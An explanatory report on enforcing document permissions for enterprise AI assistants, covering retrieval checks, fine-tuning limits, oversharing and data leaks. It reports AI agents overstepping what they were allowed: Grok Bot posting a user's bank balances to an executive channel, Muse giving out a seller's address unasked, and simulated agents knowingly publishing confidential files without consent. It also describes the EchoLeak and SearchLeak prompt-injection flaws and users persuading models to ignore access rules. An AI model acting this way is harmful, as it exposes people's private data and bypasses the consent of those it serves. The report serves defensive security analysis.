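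He measured how often ordinary questions brought forbidden material into the model's prompt this way. It happened in 95% of queries on a synthetic collection of 1,000 company documents, 69.5% on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and 8.5% on sections of US company filings. With the same permission checks but no graph, the rate was zero on all three. The rate rose with the number of shared names connecting the documents, so a company whose departments all deal with the same suppliers might have a rate closer to Enron's.

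Rechecking permissions at each link reduced the rate to zero on all three collections and added negligible delay. Thornton counted what entered the prompt but did not test whether the model repeated it.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

A permission list controls who may open a document, while a sensitivity label describes how carefully people and software should treat it. The author can apply a label such as "confidential", or software can apply one after scanning the text for patterns such as bank details. The label has an effect only where other software acts on it, for example by encrypting the file.

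A data loss prevention rule combines a condition, such as a label or a pattern in the text, with an action, such as blocking the assistant, warning the user or recording the event. Suppose the warehouse plan, document D, had the label "directors only", and a company rule kept files with that label out of the assistant. Priya's question would not turn up the plan, even though its permission list wrongly includes all staff. The rule would probably keep the plan out of answers to directors too, so they would have to open it themselves.

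A second layer is most useful when it fails independently of the first, but someone who accidentally shares a plan with the whole company may well have forgotten to label it too. The rule must also cover the assistant being used, and in Microsoft's connector tests it did not cover three of the four products. Finally, the product must apply the rule correctly. In early 2026, Copilot failed to do so with some labelled emails.

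Rules that inspect the wording of an answer are easier to get around. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small model, Qwen3-8B. A sentence like "The fee is now £120,000" could reveal the key fact in the executives' emails without copying eight words in a row. The survey also describes a filter that blocked English requests designed to extract private data but still allowed leaks in response to 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili queries.

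### Letting a model judge access

The permission list on document B can grant or deny Priya access to the whole thread, but it can't give her access to only the fee. A language model could in principle read a description of her job and decide which parts of the thread to show her.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, December 2025) describes a system that first gives a model the question and a description of each role. The model works out which roles could plausibly ask that question, and the system blocks the question if the user's role is not among them. The system then adds the role to the search query and discards passages with a cosine similarity below 0.5. After the model writes an answer, a smaller model compares it with the retrieved text, and the main model checks whether the answer suits the user's role.

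Companies rarely release their private documents for research, so Lorenzo and colleagues used the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Their documents were 603 spell descriptions, each tagged with the kinds of character that may use the spell. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

With the best of four small models, it made the right decision 85% of the time. Its F1 score was 89%. F1 combines precision (P), here the share of blocked questions that deserved blocking, with recall (R), the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked:

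F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2 × 0.87 × 0.91 ÷ (0.87 + 0.91) ≈ 0.89

A fixed filter that simply matched the user's role against the tags reached 91% accuracy and an F1 of 93%.

An error rate of 15% means 150 wrong decisions in every 1,000. The precision and recall imply that about 60 of them would release something forbidden and about 90 would block a legitimate question. Two-thirds of the test questions were forbidden, but the share is surely much lower in most offices. The table applies the same error rates to a company where only 50 questions in 1,000 are forbidden.

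| Questions in 1,000 that are forbidden | Wrongly released | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 671, as in the test | About 60 | About 90 |
| 50, as an illustration | About 5 | About 260 |

In the second case, staff would lose more than a quarter of their legitimate answers, and the system would still disclose something forbidden about five times. Many employees would probably stop using it.

The gap between 85% and 91% also understates the difference between the two kinds of check. Lorenzo and colleagues trace the fixed filter's mistakes to other parts of the system. Sometimes the similarity cut-off discarded a document the answer needed, and sometimes the model described a spell it had learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned Priya's unpublished contract in training. If the permission list is accurate, a fixed check gives the same result however she words her question, whereas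 a model may change its decision when she rephrases it. Liu and colleagues cite a separate confidentiality filter whose recall fell to about 74% when users left out the project's name.

Fixed checks are only as accurate as the data they use, and the model-based approach lets a company describe a new role in plain language. Lorenzo and colleagues used small models that a company can run on its own machines, so a stronger model might well do better. They did not measure the delay from the extra steps and acknowledge that the accuracy gap could be unacceptable where the stakes are high.

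### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The simplest approach is to give the model all the passages and add an instruction such as "Do not reveal the emails to procurement staff". The model's input then includes the £120,000 figure. The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but no other software prevents the model from including the figure in its answer.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions in the prompt stop models from disclosing restricted details, using synthetic healthcare records and two small models. With no instructions about permissions, both models disclosed restricted details about 97% of the time. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered the rate to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's rate was 14.0% when users tried to persuade it to ignore the rules, for instance by claiming to be administrators. The instructions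 also made Qwen's permitted answers worse, cutting their F1 score from 0.77 to 0.54.

More specific instructions may not help much. *MemArena* (2026) marked each item in the prompt as allowed or denied, and the five models tested still disclosed between 71% and 99% of the denied items. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. But even a model that followed its instructions 99.9% of the time would probably disclose a denied document if an agent asked about it thousands of times.

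Sun and colleagues' own method adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. It reduced leaks to zero on Llama and to 2.5% on Qwen, with almost no loss of speed. They recommend adding it to existing access control, not replacing that control, because the method offers no formal guarantee. It could be a useful backstop when a forbidden passage gets past the filter.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a language model should not decide who ought to receive a document. It proposes a fixed gate that applies a policy, written by someone accountable for it, before the model receives any data. The gate does not take the user's request as input, so a user cannot gain access by giving a persuasive reason for needing the document.

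The same principle applies to assistants that query databases. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) compared a system that ran each query directly with one that first checked permissions outside the model. On 21 synthetic questions, the direct system broke the access policy seven times, while the one that checked permissions first never did. Both were right on 90% of the questions they should have answered.

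Ahmed also considers questions that are only partly permitted. If Priya asked for every supplier's exit fees but could see only some of them, the system might refuse, ask her to narrow the question, or give her the fees she can see and explain that the list is incomplete. It should check permissions before it asks her which supplier she meant, because a list of possible matches could include a company whose dealings with her own are still confidential.

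## When other people will see the answer

The permission checks above cover only the person who asks the question. They are enough if Priya alone reads the answer, but assistants also draft emails, edit shared documents and reply in group channels. Suppose the supplier's account manager emails Priya to ask whether her company will renew the contract, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant can use her permissions to retrieve the warehouse plan and write that the company will need fewer deliveries once the site closes. Priya could have opened the plan herself, but if she sends the draft, the supplier may hear about the closure before the warehouse staff do.

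Nobody in this example is trying to steal anything. Much earlier research on leaks dealt with attackers, but an agent can also expose sensitive data while carrying out a harmless request, as Baek, Noh and colleagues observe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Their institutions, the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, tested agents together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) lists a lack of audience awareness as one kind of leak, for example when an agent sends internal notes to someone outside the company.

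### A rule for several readers

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, argue that software should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model a document. If R₁ is the set of documents the first person may open, R₂ is the second person's set, and so on, the assistant may use only the documents that appear in every set:

allowed = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

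Everyone who receives an email counts, including people copied in. For a shared document, the software has to check everyone with read access, even if most of them will never look at it.

The rule has an exception for text that a person reviews before it goes out. If the assistant only writes a draft and Priya sends it, she can explicitly consent to using a document that the recipient isn't allowed to open. If the assistant sends messages by itself, the software must keep that document out of the prompt.

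The supplier's account manager may open none of the four documents, so the calculation for Priya's reply is:

{A, C, D} ∩ ∅ = ∅

An assistant that sends email by itself could thank the account manager, but it could not use the contract (document A) to discuss the exit fee. If Priya reviews the draft, the assistant can ask her whether it may use the contract. She would probably agree, since the supplier signed it and has its own copy. The software can't tell this from the permission list, which covers only her company's copy. Priya should refuse to release the warehouse plan, so the assistant has to ask about each document separately. It doesn't need to ask about document B, because delegated access already keeps that document from her.

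Inside the company, the rule can make an answer less accurate. The table shows what happens when Priya asks about the exit fee in different places and nobody grants an exception.

| Who will read the answer | Documents they may all open | Fee the assistant can find |
|---|---|---|
| Priya alone | A, C, D | £200,000 or £250,000 |
| Priya and the rest of procurement | A, C, D | £200,000 or £250,000 |
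| Priya, procurement and a warehouse manager | C, D | £250,000 |
| Priya and the supplier | None | None |

The warehouse manager belongs to neither procurement nor legal, so when he is in the channel, the assistant can't use the signed contract and is left with the old draft. It would then give everyone the wrong fee. It could also tell him that his site is about to close, because the permission list on document D wrongly includes all staff.

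Larger groups usually have fewer documents in common. Suppose Priya may open 200 documents and each of six colleagues may open half of them, independently of the others. The number that all seven may open is, on average:

200 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3

Real permissions aren't independent, and colleagues in one department share far more of them than estimated. The estimate is closer for a project channel with one person from each of seven departments, where people would also find a shared assistant especially useful.

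Channel membership also changes. Someone who joins next month can usually read this month's answers, and a check made when the answers were written could not have included that person. A company could hide old answers from new members, or recheck the assistant's earlier messages whenever someone joins.

Assistants in group channels already work across a company's conversations. Anthropic promotes Claude Tag, its assistant for the messaging service Slack, as able to learn about a company from many channels, so that users don't have to explain the background to each task (Fortune, June 2026). If an assistant carries information from one channel to another, its software needs to check who can read the second channel.

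### Bank balances in a company channel

In October, an AI agent wrote a "monthly financial audit" of the personal finances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, and posted it to the executive team's channel in his company's Slack. The post appeared under Mac's name, gave his bank balances and itemised his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym he was building. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's account and his exchange with the agent, Grok Bot, which is made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. When Mac complained, the agent replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there.

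Mac was allowed to see his own bank balance, so checking only his permissions would not have stopped the post. Reports give two explanations for why the agent sent the balance to the wrong place, and both could be true. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects the leak with several agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a brief second-hand report in Ukrainian, attributes it to a mix-up between chat names.

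If the agent did confuse two chats, a check at retrieval might not have helped. The software would have received a request for a report that only Mac was to read, confirmed that he was authorised, and released the data. Bhatt and colleagues require the check before the model receives a document. To catch this kind of mistake, software would also have to check, before the agent posts a message, that everyone in the channel is allowed to see its sources. As with summaries, this works only if the software has a record of the sources. The bank data, which did not come from a company file store, would also need a permission list. The simplest list would contain only Mac's name.

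### When consent is a weak safeguard

A complete ban on sharing personal information would make many ordinary tasks impossible. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a man in Toronto who let Meta's agent Muse sell his computer keyboard online. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer the seller's home address without telling the seller, and the buyer turned up outside his house late at night. The buyer needed an address to collect the keyboard, so a ban on sharing it would have prevented the sale. A single question to the seller, just before Muse sent the address, would have been enough.

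If people were often asked questions like this, they would approve them out of habit, as they do with consent screens. Priya might write to suppliers 30 times a day. Since suppliers can open almost none of her company's files, nearly every useful draft would need her approval, and by the afternoon she might approve the warehouse plan along with the contract without checking.

A user may also lack the authority to give consent. Priya may be allowed to read a contract but not to send its terms to another supplier. Bhatt and colleagues treat the user's consent as sufficient, but a company could reasonably keep a separate list of people who may release certain documents. They describe their rule as provably protecting confidentiality, but the proof assumes correct permission lists, and once a user can grant exceptions, protection depends partly on the user's judgement. They also acknowledge that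 prompt injection can lead an assistant to disclose a fact in a draft without the user recognising it.

Consent also fails if the agent doesn't ask for it. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports on a simulation in which Cyberhaven, a data security company, gave the same marketing task to agents running on five models. Each agent had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance, using internal files that included board papers and customer data. The sensitive files were marked confidential.

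Confidential information became public in 87 of the 100 runs. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed it in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those runs they made entire confidential files public. The other two models disclosed it in 30 of 40 runs. The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway.

The researchers programmed a simulated user to answer any request for permission by telling the agent to use its own judgement. A real manager would often have been stricter, so the overall figure may be higher than it would be with a careful manager. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent published the confidential material without first mentioning it to the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. In these cases, even a careful manager could not have refused permission in time.

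Automated software judged the runs, and people then reviewed 29 of them. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's exact classification in 26. The basic finding therefore looks fairly solid for this simulation. But the simulation covers only one invented company and one task, which was to publish something, so the 87% leak rate can't be assumed to hold for office work in general. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the subject. On 5 November, less than four weeks before the report on the simulation, Cyberhaven (2026) launched a data security product for agents. The experiment did not include that product, so the results don't show whether it would have prevented any of the disclosures.

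The all-readers rule would have kept the board papers out of the report, because the public may not open them. Applied strictly, it would probably have excluded the ordinary sales figures too, since those were also internal, leaving the agent little to write about. Before the agent starts, someone at the company could choose the figures it is willing to publish and give the agent only those. Approving a page of figures is easier than searching a finished report for facts that came from a board paper.

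Similar mistakes have happened outside simulations. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations published openly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Glow, which also sells to companies, blames AI coding agents that attached screenshots to code changes they submitted for review. The developers were allowed to see their own unreleased work, but the agents put the images where anyone could see them.

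More capable models may not solve the problem, because the evidence on whether they leak less is mixed. A study of agents in companies, reported by LeadDev, found violation rates of up to 51% among leading models, and more leakage as capability increased. In Cyberhaven's simulation, however, the open-weight models, which are generally less capable, did worse than the other two.

### Models trained on company documents

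A company can also put its information into the model itself through fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as the company's contracts. This teaches the model how the company writes and works, but the model also absorbs some of the documents' content, and software can't filter that content out by passage when someone asks a question. A model fine-tuned on the finance director's emails might repeat a sentence from them or state the £120,000 fee in different words.

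Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply their rule before anyone uses the model. If T is the set of documents used for fine-tuning and R is the set a person may open, that person may use the model only if:

T ⊆ R

In words, the person must be allowed to read every training document. One forbidden document among 10,000 is enough to exclude someone.

The paper considers several less restrictive methods and finds that none guarantees confidentiality. A company can remove names and account numbers before training, but the documents will still describe its strategy. It can scan the model's answers for sensitive material, but the scanner can't determine which training document a statement came from or whether the user was allowed to read it.

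Differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training, does offer a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, it limits how much any single record can change the probability of a given result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, one record can raise the probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. But a company secret often appears in many records. For a group of ten related emails, the limit becomes e^(10 × 0.5), or about 148, which offers little protection. The company could reduce ε to protect the whole group, but Bhatt and colleagues argue that the model would then be too inaccurate to be useful.

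Under their rule, the company instead has to decide which documents to train on and who may use the resulting model. They represent the choice as a bipartite graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to every document that person may open. A biclique in this graph is a set of people and a set of documents that all of those people may open. The company can train a model on those documents and give it to that group without breaking the rule.

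Take Priya, the head of legal and the finance director. Priya may open A, C and D, the head of legal may open all four documents, and the finance director may open B, C and D. The company has four options that it can't enlarge without breaking the rule:

| Who may use the model | Training documents | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| All three people | C, D | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Priya and the head of legal | A, C, D | 2 × 3 = 6 |
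| The head of legal and the finance director | B, C, D | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The head of legal alone | A, B, C, D | 1 × 4 = 4 |

A model for all three people could be trained only on an outdated draft and a plan that most staff should never have seen. Adding the signed contract would exclude the finance director, adding the emails would exclude Priya, and adding both would leave only one user.

If an administrator specifies who should have access to the model, software can simply select every document that all of those people may open. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most lines, as a compromise between including many users and including many documents. Finding this biclique is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

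Their shortcut starts from existing permission lists. For each distinct list, the software finds all the documents everyone on the list may open, then adds anyone else who may open all of them. It discards any result with too few people or documents and keeps the one with the most lines between people and documents. This works well where a small number of permission lists cover most of a company's files. It finds the largest biclique whenever the people in that biclique exactly match one of the lists.

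At Priya's company, the shortcut would find the three options with six lines each, and their equal scores give no reason to prefer one. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a company could give some people or documents more weight. If the signed contract counted as three documents, the model for Priya and the head of legal would have the highest score, 2 × 5 = 10. Somebody would still have to decide that the contract was worth three times as much as the warehouse plan.

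Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own data. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many documents the method leaves out in practice, or how much worse the models are as a result.

When several people are in a conversation, the rule covers both the fine-tuned model and any documents the assistant retrieves. For an email to the supplier, the assistant must therefore use a general-purpose model that wasn't trained on private company documents, because nobody at the supplier is allowed to read them. Priya's reply might then lack the company's usual style as well as its facts.

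Errors in permission lists are also harder to correct once a model has learned from the documents. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong and can change. Suppose the company trains a model for Priya and the head of legal on A, C and D, then discovers the mistake in the warehouse plan's permission list and restricts the plan to directors. It can correct the plan's entries in the search index that night, but Priya would have to stop using the model until the company had trained a replacement without the plan.

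## What can still leak when permissions are enforced

Suppose Priya's company checks permissions at every search and never shows an answer to the wrong reader. Its assistant can still tell her about the warehouse closure because document D is open to all staff by mistake. Even if someone corrects the document's access list, she might work out the closure from other documents that nobody thought to restrict. A fault in the assistant, or a stranger's email that misdirects it, can also expose files that the company's rules should have protected.

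### How permissions become too wide

In the Microsoft blog post *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most oversharing inside companies to settings rather than malice. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, has a built-in group called "everyone except external users". Anyone who adds that group to a site, perhaps to avoid entering names individually, opens the site to the whole company. A site's privacy setting or a sharing menu that defaults to "everyone" can have the same effect.

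A new file normally inherits the permissions of the folder it is in. This saves work, but the person who saves the file may not know who can read the folder. Microsoft has observed that users don't always check permissions before uploading, and that some prefer to share with large groups instead of individuals. A director could have exposed the warehouse plan by saving it in a folder that the facilities team had opened to all staff for fire-drill instructions.

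Permission inheritance can also break. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes folders that are open to more people than the restricted library that contains them. An administrator who checks only the library will miss these folders.

Access also builds up as people change jobs. Petri describes employees who keep access to their old department's files "for a while" after a move, until the IT staff lose track. If one of Priya's colleagues moved from payroll to procurement three years ago, an assistant acting for him may still be able to read everyone's salary.

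Old sharing links also create excess access, since many never expire. In a discussion on an event page by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee explained that Copilot can return a file as soon as the company-wide group has access to it. If a file is open only to people with a link, however, Copilot won't show it to a user who has never clicked that link. The group is therefore the more immediate problem for Copilot, though a link that needs no sign-in also lets outsiders open the file.

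### Why fast search changes the risk

If Priya opened one file a minute, she would need about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check 100,000 files for ones exposed by mistake. An assistant can search an index of all 100,000 in seconds. Bargury, the security executive, told John that enterprise systems relied on enough friction to deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

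An AI assistant can show users sensitive files they weren't looking for. In the comedy sketch that prompted John's article, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. The sketch is fictional, but Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes much the same mechanism. Sensitive personnel files on a site open to the whole company may go unnoticed for years, then appear when someone asks a question that matches them. Microsoft calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

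A company that installs an assistant changes its risk, even though Copilot did not create the permissions that Petri's title blames. EPC Group, a consultancy that sells permission clean-ups, points out that permissions are the same the day after deployment as the day before, but finding data has become much easier.

### How much companies overshare

A widely repeated figure is that companies overshare 16% of their business-critical data. It comes from Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report Q1 2023* (2023). Concentric sells software that finds and fixes oversharing, and it used that software to scan 500 million of its customers' files in the second half of 2022. The average customer had about 5 million business-critical files, of which the software judged 802,000 to be at risk:

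802,000 ÷ 5,000,000 ≈ 16%

About 83% of the files at risk were open to the wrong people inside the company, and the rest to outsiders.

The software made this judgement by comparing each file with similar ones. If most contracts are open only to the legal department and one is also open to engineering, the software flags the exception. That exception may not be a mistake, because the engineers may have needed the contract. But if a company shares all its contracts too widely, the software won't flag any of them. The 16% could therefore be too high or too low.

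The figure is also older than it often looks. Petri presents it as research from 2025, and Stone (2025), in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained*, quoted it on Concentric's website that September without saying when the scans took place. A later report, Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2023* (2024), counts 1.1 million files at risk out of about 6 million, or 18%. But it gives the same number of files shared with everyone as the earlier edition, 160,078, although the sample had doubled to a billion records, so Concentric may have carried over some of its old figures.

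Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025*, which covers January to June 2025, found that on average 57% of the records customers shared across the whole organisation contained sensitive information. This figure doesn't show what share of a company's sensitive records is open to all staff. If a company shares 100 records with all staff and 57 are sensitive, the figure is 57% whether the company has locked away another 50 sensitive records or 5 million. Concentric also left out values below 1,000, on the assumption that those customers had already fixed the problem, which would tend to raise its average counts.

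Varonis, another security vendor, examined 1,000 companies' systems for *Data Security Report Reveals 99% of Orgs Have Sensitive Information Exposed* (2025). *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security*, from CPABC, an accountants' association in British Columbia, reports that 90% of the organisations had sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot. The average organisation had exposed more than 25,000 sensitive folders. A company could presumably count towards the 90% with only a handful of files, and a few very large companies could have raised the average number of folders.

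All of these figures come from firms that sell a remedy, and their customers may not be typical. Microsoft also sells remedies, but it has some reason to play down a problem with its own product, and it still agrees that oversharing is common. Most large companies have probably overshared some sensitive files, but nobody has established the typical proportion with any precision.

### What it costs to fix oversharing

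Checking every suspect file by hand is impractical. At one minute each, Concentric's 802,000 files would take one person 13,367 hours, or more than seven years of work. Companies therefore tend to start with sites and groups, where one correction can restrict access to thousands of files.

In an access review, an administrator sends each site's owner a list of who can open the site, and the owner removes access or explains why people need it. The owner is more likely than the IT department to know whether the warehouse team needs a folder, but owners tend to approve almost everything. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* describes such reviews as slow and costly, and attributes the low rate of removal to poor usability. In one case, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined, although about a fifth were probably excessive.

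This is understandable, because an owner who removes access that someone needs will soon hear about it, but may never hear about excess access left in place. In a study with 102 people, the researchers tested whether a default choice would help. Participants changed which permissions they revoked, saved time and felt less stress, but the researchers concluded that better decisions overall would need more advanced methods.

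Software can help choose what to review first. According to Minasyan, Microsoft's default assessment runs every week on a company's 100 most active SharePoint sites. That makes sense for finding the most-used files, but the warehouse plan could easily be on a site no one has visited since the spring. An administrator would have to set up a custom assessment to cover that site.

EPC Group estimates that a full clean-up takes 8 to 16 weeks, or six months if the company-wide group has spread to individual files. It earns money from this work, so it may not be a neutral judge of how much is necessary. Microsoft rates the effort as "medium", but that rating covers the assessment and coordination of repairs, and Microsoft doesn't estimate the hours. Both say the work has to continue afterwards because employees keep creating files and links. Some staff will also lose access they had come to rely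 on.

Expiring links take less work because access ends without a review, but they also stop working for employees who still need the file. Expiry does not end access through a group or a folder, so it would not have protected the warehouse plan. A company can also change the default from a link for all staff to one for named people.

Another option, which Minasyan suggests, is to automatically delete files that no one has modified recently. This could improve both privacy and the accuracy of answers by removing document C, the outdated draft. But nobody edits a contract after signing it, so a rule based only on when a file was last modified could delete document A too.

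### Keeping sites out of the assistant's search

A company that can't wait for a clean-up can hide a whole site from the assistant with a setting Microsoft calls Restricted Content Discovery. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that the setting stops a site's files from appearing in Copilot and company-wide search but doesn't change their permissions. Priya could still open the warehouse plan if she had its address or searched for it within the site. With the plan open, she could ask Copilot to summarise it.

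The setting can take over a week to affect search and Copilot on sites with more than 500,000 items. It also can't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own work files.

Until this summer, the setting had another gap, which let Copilot find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Office365ITPros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was closing the gap, and said the practical effect would probably be small. The exception was useful in some cases, because people often want help with files they have recently edited.

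Hiding sites also makes an assistant less useful. Suppose an administrator hides the legal department's site, which holds the signed contract. Priya can still read the contract herself, but when she asks about the exit fee, the assistant finds only the old draft and gives its figure of £250,000. Microsoft warns that overuse of the setting can lead to "inaccurate or incomplete results", and describes it as a way to gain time while a company fixes its permissions.

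Microsoft is also withdrawing an older setting that limits search to sites an administrator has approved. *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (Berry, 2024, updated in July) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for its retirement. Much of the oversharing is on forgotten sites. The older setting keeps these out of search because nobody has approved them, while Restricted Content Discovery leaves them in until someone hides them.

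### Facts that no single document contains

Suppose the company corrects the permission list on document D, so that only directors can open the warehouse plan. Priya can still read three ordinary documents. A property schedule shows that the warehouse lease ends in March, a delivery timetable shows all lorries going to another site from April, and a recruitment page lists no vacancies at the warehouse after February. None of them mentions a closure. If Priya asks the assistant what is happening to the supplier's deliveries next year, it might combine the three and tell her that the warehouse is probably closing.

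Document-level permissions can't stop the closure from leaking to Priya, because she is allowed to read all three documents and each check correctly succeeds. The closure has no permission list of its own, since it appears in none of the documents. The company could hide the timetable, but the drivers need it.

Nor could anyone review every combination in advance. If Priya may open 200 documents, the number of possible groups of three is:

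(200 × 199 × 198) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,313,400

Most of those combinations reveal nothing, and a reviewer would have to know about the closure already to recognise the one that matters.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes controlled tests of the same problem, in which sensitive facts are split across several agents. One agent might have a table that matches ID numbers to names, and another a table that matches the same numbers to products. Someone who can question both agents can use the numbers to link names to products, which neither table does alone. If the product is a medicine, the link may reveal a named person's illness.

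*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) calls this the mosaic effect and gives an example from public websites. Someone posts a conference's acceptance email with the name covered up and says it is for their first paper. Another post mentions food near campus, and the site displays the city. An agent can narrow down who the person is by comparing these clues with the conference's public list of papers, authors and institutions. A human could do this too, but few people would spend an afternoon on it.

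Controls that check each answer an agent gives, as well as each document it reads, can fail for the same reason. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, uses "composition" to mean a disclosure that emerges only from two or more answers, and identifies it as the kind of leak that step-by-step controls address least. Priya might ask about the lease on Monday and the lorries on Thursday, and each answer would be harmless on its own.

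Limiting the assistant to the task would help somewhat. If it could read only documents about this supplier's contract, it would not see the recruitment page. But the same limit would prevent many useful answers, because companies buy assistants largely to combine information from different places. The agents in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* could also combine harmless facts to answer legitimate questions, and software can't easily allow those combinations while blocking the ones that reveal sensitive information.

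The conclusion may also be wrong, even though all three documents are accurate. The company may be moving to a larger warehouse next door and keeping all the staff, in which case Priya could start a rumour about a closure.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had marked "confidential", despite data loss prevention policies meant to stop it from processing them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the failure to what Microsoft called a "code issue", which affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have worked normally.

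Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft acknowledged it in a service notice on 3 February and was distributing a fix a week later. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros tested its own system with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents. Office365ITPros also questioned how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since confidential emails that people send end up in Sent Items.

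Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that it had deployed the fix worldwide and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The affected emails were ones the users had written themselves. If the finance director had labelled his emails about the exit fee, Copilot could have summarised them for him, but the fault would not have shown them to Priya. The label could fail while the permission list still worked because the two controls were separate.

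Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". That is hard to reconcile with the policy's failure, for some weeks, to keep those emails out of Copilot as intended. A company may have a good reason for such a rule even when the user wrote the email. For example, the finance director might paste a summary containing the fee into a message to someone who should not see it.

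### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Prompt injection can do more damage, because an outsider may receive the data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and Copilot could follow them and pass on information from the recipient's emails, spreadsheets and chats without the recipient clicking anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

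Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. It first attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May, and Aim waited until June to publish. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists no exploitation in an assessment made three days after publication.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the underlying design flaw was that agents process trusted and untrusted data together. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarm about them, but assistants ordinarily do process both kinds of data together.

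SearchLeak, a flaw Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected Copilot's search feature for businesses. An attacker needed a user to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and could then obtain emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported no evidence of malicious use.

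Attackers could also reach one-time login codes, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), an alert from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The Next Web adds password-reset links, which can stay valid for several minutes. A thief who obtained one from Priya's inbox might get into a system that the assistant had no connection to, and a count of exposed files would not include that damage.

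The SearchLeak attack could reach only what the signed-in user could open. Delegated access therefore limited the exposure, but it did not stop the data from being sent to someone else. If the assistant had used a broad service account with no filter, a similar attack on one employee could have reached the whole company's files.

### What narrower access achieves

Least privilege can't prevent a flaw like EchoLeak, but it reduces how much an attacker can take. Suppose an employee's account can reach 100,000 sensitive files and the company cuts that to 5,000:

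100,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20

A failure of this account can now expose at most one-twentieth as much as before. The chance of a failure is unchanged because the flaw is in Microsoft's software, not in the permission lists. The table uses an illustrative 2% chance of failure each year and the worst case, in which the attacker takes everything the account can reach.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files the account can reach | 100,000 | 5,000 |
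| Chance of a failure in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Most files that one failure can expose | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Average number exposed per year | 2,000 | 100 |

Reducing the number of files an AI system can read may not reduce the potential harm by the same factor. If the company removes access to 95,000 old invoices but not to the payroll, the system can no longer read most of the files, but the risk may be only slightly lower. The company would do better to start with the files whose disclosure would do the most harm.

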